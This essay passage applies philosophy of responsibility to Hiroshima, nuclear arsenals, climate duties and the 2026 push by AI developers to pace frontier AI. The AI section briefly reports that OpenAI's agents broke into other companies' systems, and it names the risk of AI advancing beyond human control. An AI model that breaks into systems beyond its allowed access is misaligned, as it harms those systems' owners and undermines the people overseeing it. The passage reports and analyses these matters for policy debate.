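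Anders thought modern technology can make people "guiltlessly guilty". Someone who performs a small, harmless-looking task, like a screw in a machine, can help cause something he could never have imagined and would never have approved. Anders argued that most people feel nothing because they can produce far more than they can picture. He therefore saw Eatherly's distress as a sign of health, and told him he was right to be unable to cope. Eatherly replied that society couldn't accept his guilt without recognising its own far deeper guilt.

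The American journalist William Bradford Huie disputed this story in 1964, arguing that Eatherly had shown little remorse in the early years, that the Air Force had dropped him for cheating in an examination, and that he had come to enjoy his fame. Another journalist, Ronnie Dugger, defended Eatherly. Huie may well have been right about Eatherly's motives. If so, Anders chose a poor example, but his argument doesn't depend on Eatherly's sincerity.

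But "guiltlessly guilty" conflates causing harm with being to blame for it, which the earlier distinctions separate. Eatherly was a cause of what happened, and he had every reason to feel the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver, but he may not have been to blame. He knew the bomb was enormously powerful, because officers had briefed the crews two days before, but he had no say over its use. His contribution also depends on how the outcome is described. If he had reported thick cloud, the bomber would probably have gone to Kokura or Nagasaki, so his report had a large effect on which city was bombed but made almost no difference to whether one was.

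### President, scientific director and plant worker

| | Contribution | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | Let the plan go ahead | Knew the bomb's power, but may have misunderstood the target | Could stop it at any time |
| Oppenheimer | Led the design and advised against a demonstration | Knew the effects well and Japan's situation hardly at all | Could object or resign, but not stop it |
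| Operator at Oak Ridge | Separated a tiny part of the uranium | Knew only that it was war work | Could leave the job |

Truman's responsibility is the greatest of the three. If he really thought the victims would be soldiers and sailors, he is less to blame for intending what happened, but that isn't much of an excuse. He and Stimson had talked about sparing Kyoto, so he knew the list contained cities, and he could have asked how many people lived in Hiroshima. His blame for the deaths also depends on whether the bombing was justified. His defenders say the bombs ended the war and prevented a bloodier invasion. If that is true, and nothing milder would have worked, the bombing may have been right, but he would still have to answer for never asking whether something milder might work.

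Oppenheimer's work running the laboratory is easier to excuse than his advice on using the bomb. He joined for a good reason, and the Army would have looked for another director if he had refused. But the Target Committee met in his office, he argued against a demonstration, and he signed the advice that there was no acceptable alternative to military use. In that same advice, he and his three colleagues disclaimed any special competence in political and military questions. He later admitted, in a remark that Malloy quotes, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." An adviser who knows that he lacks the facts should say so and stop there, and Oppenheimer's failure to do that was his own fault rather than the physicists' as a group.

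The operator at Oak Ridge deserves no blame for Hiroshima. She helped make the bomb, but the Army had made sure she couldn't know that, and she could lose her job for asking questions. Any blame for her ignorance belongs to the people who kept the work secret, and in wartime they had some reason to.

These three positions leave out Stimson and Groves, who may have mattered most after Truman. Stimson understood the moral objections better than anyone else in the government and recommended the attack anyway. On Malloy's account, Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided to ignore factories, but apparently let Stimson go on believing that the bomb would be aimed at a war plant. Groves also held back the petition. An inquiry limited to the top of the hierarchy and the famous scientist would miss Groves.

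### The arsenals that came later

None of these people had the power to end human life in 1945. According to the telegram Stimson showed Truman, perhaps three more bombs would be ready in September and seven or more in December. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and about 31,000 in 1967, when the Soviet Union also had thousands.

The participants foresaw this. Bush and Conant warned Stimson in September 1944 about hydrogen bombs and a global arms race. Stimson told Truman in April 1945 that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". The scientists who signed Szilard's petition wrote that there was almost no limit to the destructive power that would follow. None of them could truthfully plead ignorance, so it is fair to ask what they did with the knowledge. The Interim Committee advised against approaching the Soviet Union about international control before using the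 bomb. This is the charge that connects 1945 most directly with the arms race, but it is a modest one, because Stalin already had spies at Los Alamos and might have built his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

Foreseeing an arsenal is still different from building it. Each expansion required a decision, and most of the people deciding were new: Stalin and his scientists, President Eisenhower, the members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the congressmen who paid for it. Those who had been involved before didn't always agree. In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, and this time nobody doubts that the decision was his, so he has a share of responsibility for the later arsenals that Oppenheimer largely lacks. Truman also refrained from using nuclear weapons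 in Korea, which Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, counts among Truman's efforts against them.

The position of the plant workers changed the most. An operator at Oak Ridge learned from the radio on 6 August 1945 what she had been making, while anyone who took a job there in 1955 knew this before starting.

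## Deciding who must prevent the harm

After the Soviet Union broke up, the government of Kazakhstan found about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some two dozen bombs, in a badly guarded metal works in the east of the country. The Soviet Union had made it for submarine reactors. Kazakhstan asked the United States for help, and in November 1994 American aircraft flew the uranium to the United States. Although the United States wasn't to blame for what the Soviet Union had left behind, it acted because it had the aircraft, specialists and money, and because it feared who might buy or steal the material.

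Unlike blame, a duty to prevent a harm depends on what has to happen next and who is in a position to do it. The same party often bears both, but a government that waited to decide whether the Soviet Union was to blame before guarding the uranium would have left it in the metal works for years.

### Four reasons to give someone the duty

The philosopher Megan Blomfield, in *Who is responsible for the climate change problem?*, defines a remedial responsibility as a special obligation to help remedy a problem, held only by those who are related to the problem in the right way. People may have caused the problem, benefited from it or simply be able to remedy it. David Miller, on whose work she draws, also counts ties of community. In Kazakhstan these grounds pointed to four different states:

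- **Having caused the danger** pointed to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.
- **Benefiting from it** pointed to Russia, which had inherited the navy the fuel was for.
- **Being able to act** pointed to the United States.
- **Being connected to it** pointed to Kazakhstan, because the uranium was on its territory and its people lived nearest.

Ability is usually the best guide in an emergency, but relying on it alone is unfair. A state that had looked after its own weapons and saved its money would have to clean up after everyone else, and careless states could count on being rescued. One answer is for the states most able to act to do so first, and for those that caused the danger or benefited from it to pay the bill later. That doesn't help when the state that caused the danger no longer exists, as happened with the Soviet Union.

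Blomfield also thinks that people look for causes too narrowly. Under the "polluter pays" principle, those who emitted more than their fair share of greenhouse gases should pay for the remedy, even if they didn't know they were exceeding it and so are not to blame. But a flood does harm only if people live in its path and lack the means to cope, and other people's injustice often explains why they do. She gives the example of several companies that dump toxic waste into a community's water. The companies should clean it up. But if racist zoning laws put the community next to the factories, or a negligent government never gave it another water supply, those responsible for these wrongs owe something too.

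Blomfield uses invented numbers to show how hard it is to divide the cost. A flood does 60 units of damage. Without climate change it would have done 10, and without an earlier injustice that left the community vulnerable it would have done 20. If we leave out one cause at a time, as climate scientists did with Chevron's emissions, the emitters account for 50 units and those responsible for the injustice for 40, which adds up to more than the total damage. Blomfield doubts that anyone knows how to separate the two shares. Because the problem is urgent, she suggests it may be more practical to charge those able to pay. Wealth is easy to measure, many wealthy parties also contributed unjustly, and charging the wealthy at least doesn't make the world more unequal.

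This argument works well for deciding who should pay first for sea walls, but less well for weapons, where the ability that matters is control rather than wealth. Switzerland could pay for dismantling a Russian warhead, but only Russia can hand it over.

### Young's social connection model

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of responsibility without blame. Her main example in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, is clothing made in sweatshops. A court looks for a culprit, such as a factory owner who locked the fire exits. Young doesn't object to that, but she thinks it leaves out the retailers who demand low prices and the shoppers who benefit from them, most of whom have broken no rule. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility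 to change those processes, which they can do only by acting with others.

So many people share this responsibility that Young needs a way to say who should do what. She offers four guides:

- **Power.** A large retailer can change how a factory treats its workers, and a single shopper can't.
- **Privilege.** People who gain from cheap clothes can usually afford to change their habits.
- **Interest.** The workers have the most to gain from change, so Young gives them a share of the responsibility too. Outsiders who act without them may also get things wrong.
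- **Collective ability.** Some people already belong to a union, church or university that could act. Students, for instance, pressed their universities to check who made the sweatshirts sold under the university's name.

Nine governments control nuclear weapons, but other countries have an interest in preventing a nuclear war and some ability to organise against one. Ireland had no nuclear weapons and no share in the blame for them, but in 1958 it began a campaign at the United Nations to stop their spread, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Ireland would have had no duty to do this if only the countries to blame for the weapons had a duty to act.

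One objection is that responsibility without blame lets powerful people off. A retailer can agree that everyone is responsible for sweatshops, join a working group and change nothing. Martha Nussbaum pressed this point in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that a person who ought to take up a task this year and hasn't done so by next year is at fault for the wasted year. Young had resisted assigning blame for such failures because she thought it makes people defensive and turns their attention to clearing their own names.

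Young could also reply that her model was meant to supplement ordinary liability, so the owner who locked the exits still goes to court. That answers part of the objection. It doesn't cover the retailer, who broke no law, but Nussbaum's amendment does. Under it, a government that inherits an arsenal isn't to blame for building it, but is to blame if it spends ten years refusing workable offers to reduce it. Young may be right that accusations are a poor way to begin a campaign, but they can still be true.

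### The duty to organise

Many of these duties require a group that can act, and sometimes there isn't one. Virginia Held blamed strangers for failing to form such a group when the need was obvious, and several philosophers have turned her charge into a duty to form one before the harm occurs. Hormio describes Elizabeth Cripps's influential version for climate change, which gives the duty to three overlapping sets of people, Polluters, The Able and The Young. Polluters bear the main burden of cutting emissions because they are doing the harm. The Able, who can help without taking on more than they can manage, must do the rest and make up for polluters who refuse. The Young have to cooperate partly for their own sake, because they will live with the results.

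None of these sets can make a decision, so it isn't clear who has the duty. Suppose a dyke above a village is leaking. Repairing it takes fifty people, and the village has no council.

Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), holds that a group can have a duty only if it has a decision procedure. The village has no such procedure, so it has no duty yet. Each villager has a duty to respond to the others in ways that will get the dyke repaired, which here means helping to form a group that can take charge of the repair. Once they elect a committee, the committee itself has a duty to see that the dyke is repaired.

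Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks the villagers can have the duty jointly before a committee exists. The duty belongs to the villagers rather than to the village, as it does to the passers-by in her car crash example. Each villager should be able to see that repairing the dyke together is their best option, and should have reason to expect the others to see it too. In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), she argues that people in this position should ask what "we" ought to do before asking what "I" ought to do.

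Bill Wringe goes further. He thinks a set of people can have a duty as a whole even if it isn't an agent, because the instructions for carrying out a duty can go to someone other than whoever has it. The duty to repair the dyke belongs to the village, for example, while the instructions go to the villagers.

Wringe applies this to humanity. He argues that everyone has a right to the means of subsistence, and that a right is empty unless somebody has a matching duty. No single person or state can secure subsistence for everyone, so he concludes that the duty falls on the world's population as a whole. One could make the same argument about a right not to die in a nuclear war. Collins would answer that humanity can't decide anything, so it can't have a duty. Schwenkenbecher also denies that humanity now has a joint duty to stop climate change. In later work she allows that very large numbers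 of people can share obligations to do things that require little coordination, such as boycotting a product, but she calls these obligations collective only in a fairly weak sense.

All three would tell the villagers to call a meeting. They would disagree if the dyke burst after every villager had made a reasonable effort to organise. Wringe could still say that the village had failed in its duty, while Collins would say that nobody had failed. Wringe's verdict has some appeal to the people downstream, who have lost their homes and want to say that somebody owed them better, but it doesn't identify anyone who should have acted differently. Collins's version seems more useful because it turns "humanity must prevent nuclear war" into tasks that particular people can carry out or neglect.

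Philosophers disagree about how much organising a person must do. According to Hormio, Aaron Maltais thinks people should vote for green candidates but that morality can't demand much more, because further efforts are so unlikely to succeed. Henry Shue says people need to build social movements. Joseph Rotblat's career suggests that organising can achieve more than acting alone. He changed little by leaving Los Alamos in 1944, but in 1957 he helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. Many historians give these meetings some credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. Although the conferences didn't make humanity an agent, they gave governments, which were already agents, better information and a way to exchange it.

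States have less excuse than individuals, since they can already make decisions and sign agreements. Toni Erskine, whom Hormio also discusses, argues that states shouldn't wait for better international bodies. In her view, they share a responsibility to form an informal "coalition of the obligated", reduce emissions together, and reform bodies such as the UN as they go.

### Public policy and the unborn

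Jonas addressed his rule to public policy because he thought private conduct has too little effect to ruin the conditions of human life. This fits Collins's view fairly well. If only governments and other organised bodies can prevent the harm, a citizen's main task is to make them do it.

But he doubted that elected governments could carry out this duty. Public agencies answer to people who can vote, complain or pay lobbyists, and future people can't do any of these things. He asked what force could represent the future in the present but didn't answer, because he thought an ethical theory had to come first. He admitted that he was stuck on that theory, because modern science had weakened people's confidence that norms have any foundation. Fear might be enough to make people act against close dangers, but not distant ones.

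Several countries have appointed officials to represent future generations without first settling the theory. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for them in 2008, but a few years later its parliament demoted the post to a deputy's job in a general ombudsman's office. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who reviews whether public bodies consider the long term. The commissioner can make recommendations but can't block decisions. These posts give future generations something like a lobby, but people alive today can weaken it whenever it gets in their way. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher in Hormio's review, therefore wants a global constitutional convention to protect future generations.

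Living people can represent the unborn to some extent. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled for young people who had challenged the country's climate law, because the law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030. But young people today won't be alive for harms that affect people born in 2200, so Jonas's worry is most serious for harms that build up slowly. A nuclear war would kill the people who vote today, so they already have their own reason to prevent it, and doing so would also protect future generations.

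### The AI developers' calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly asked for help in slowing down a technology they were building and thought might be catastrophic. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in full. The signatories wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, so that AI could advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole industry.

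*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers who signed a letter about AI wanted tools for slowing its development if that ever became necessary, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. According to a count reproduced by thezvi, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included many senior people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the letter was far too mild, and wrote that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

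By Collins's standard, the employees acted sensibly. They saw that no existing group could set the pace for everyone, and they turned to a government that could help create one. But less than six weeks later, on 4 September, three state legislators who had led the way on AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to work together until safety had caught up, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

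Competition law makes it harder for the companies to do what the legislators asked, and only the authorities can remove that obstacle. Lawfare published an argument that rivals who agreed to pause together might face antitrust claims, and that even uncertainty about this discourages them from cooperating on safety.

Eight days after the legislators' letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three parts. Each depends on a different party:

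- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside experts the access of an employee, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support.
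- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as these could be verified.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but proposed no measures. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and didn't want a slowdown to let it overtake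 the United States.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures could make each company more careful, but they don't give the companies a procedure for slowing down together.

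In a second essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and welcomed a new US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also outlined a possible law that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Anthropic itself would wait 14 days. Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

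| | Did or promised alone | Left to joint action or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators, a 14-day wait, a training delay of at least six weeks | The 60-to-90-day wait, industry-wide limits, agreements with China |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators, a pause in its own training after its agents broke into other companies' systems | Pacing the whole industry, through work led by the US government |

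### Whether the companies may pass on the duty

The companies have a fair point about the industry as a whole. In Lawford-Smith's example, a heavy car takes three people to push. Similarly, if one developer stops and the others carry on, the industry may advance nearly as fast as before. The political scientists and philosophers who hope for a global "we", such as Arias-Maldonado, can't create one in time either.

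But the companies have sometimes slowed down alone despite the pressure not to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Anthropic delayed a model without agreement from its rivals. Neither company can truthfully say that it has no control over its pace. Each can say that a longer pause would set it back further and might achieve little, but that is an argument about how much it should do alone.

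Anthropic's two waiting periods roughly show where it has drawn that line. Its own 14 days is 16 to 23 per cent of the wait it recommends for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is almost speechless at how inadequate he finds this. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when he ought to stop. Amodei describes the 14 days as a small first step. A shorter wait is defensible if a longer one would only let a less careful rival take the lead, but Anthropic would need to show that its lead is that small.

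A promise that depends on what others do can also be reasonable, as long as whoever makes it helps to bring the condition about. Lawfare quotes one leading developer's statement that it expected to slow down or pause if the others verifiably did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, dismisses a similar pledge by Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. Nobody can trust a joint slowdown without a way to verify it, so letting in evaluators helps to create the missing "we". OpenAI's decision to do the same suggests that one company's example can influence another.

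How much evaluators can contribute depends on what they are allowed to see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders can't measure the delay. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had also told investors about a delay, and lying to them would be illegal.

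Under Young's guides, the leading developers have a large share of the duty to organise because they have more power over the technology than anyone except the governments that could regulate them, they profit from it, and they already talk to one another. The US government also has a large share, since only it can change American competition law or negotiate with China on the country's behalf. It is responsible for its refusal to support a slowdown in September, but the companies are still responsible for doing what they can without its support.

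If the danger were large enough, each company should hold back whatever its rivals do, as in the race between two states, and the companies would not need to act as a "we". Amodei denies that AI is that dangerous when its makers are careful, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Without any rival's consent, Anthropic could say in advance which findings would make it stop and let outside evaluators decide whether they had occurred.
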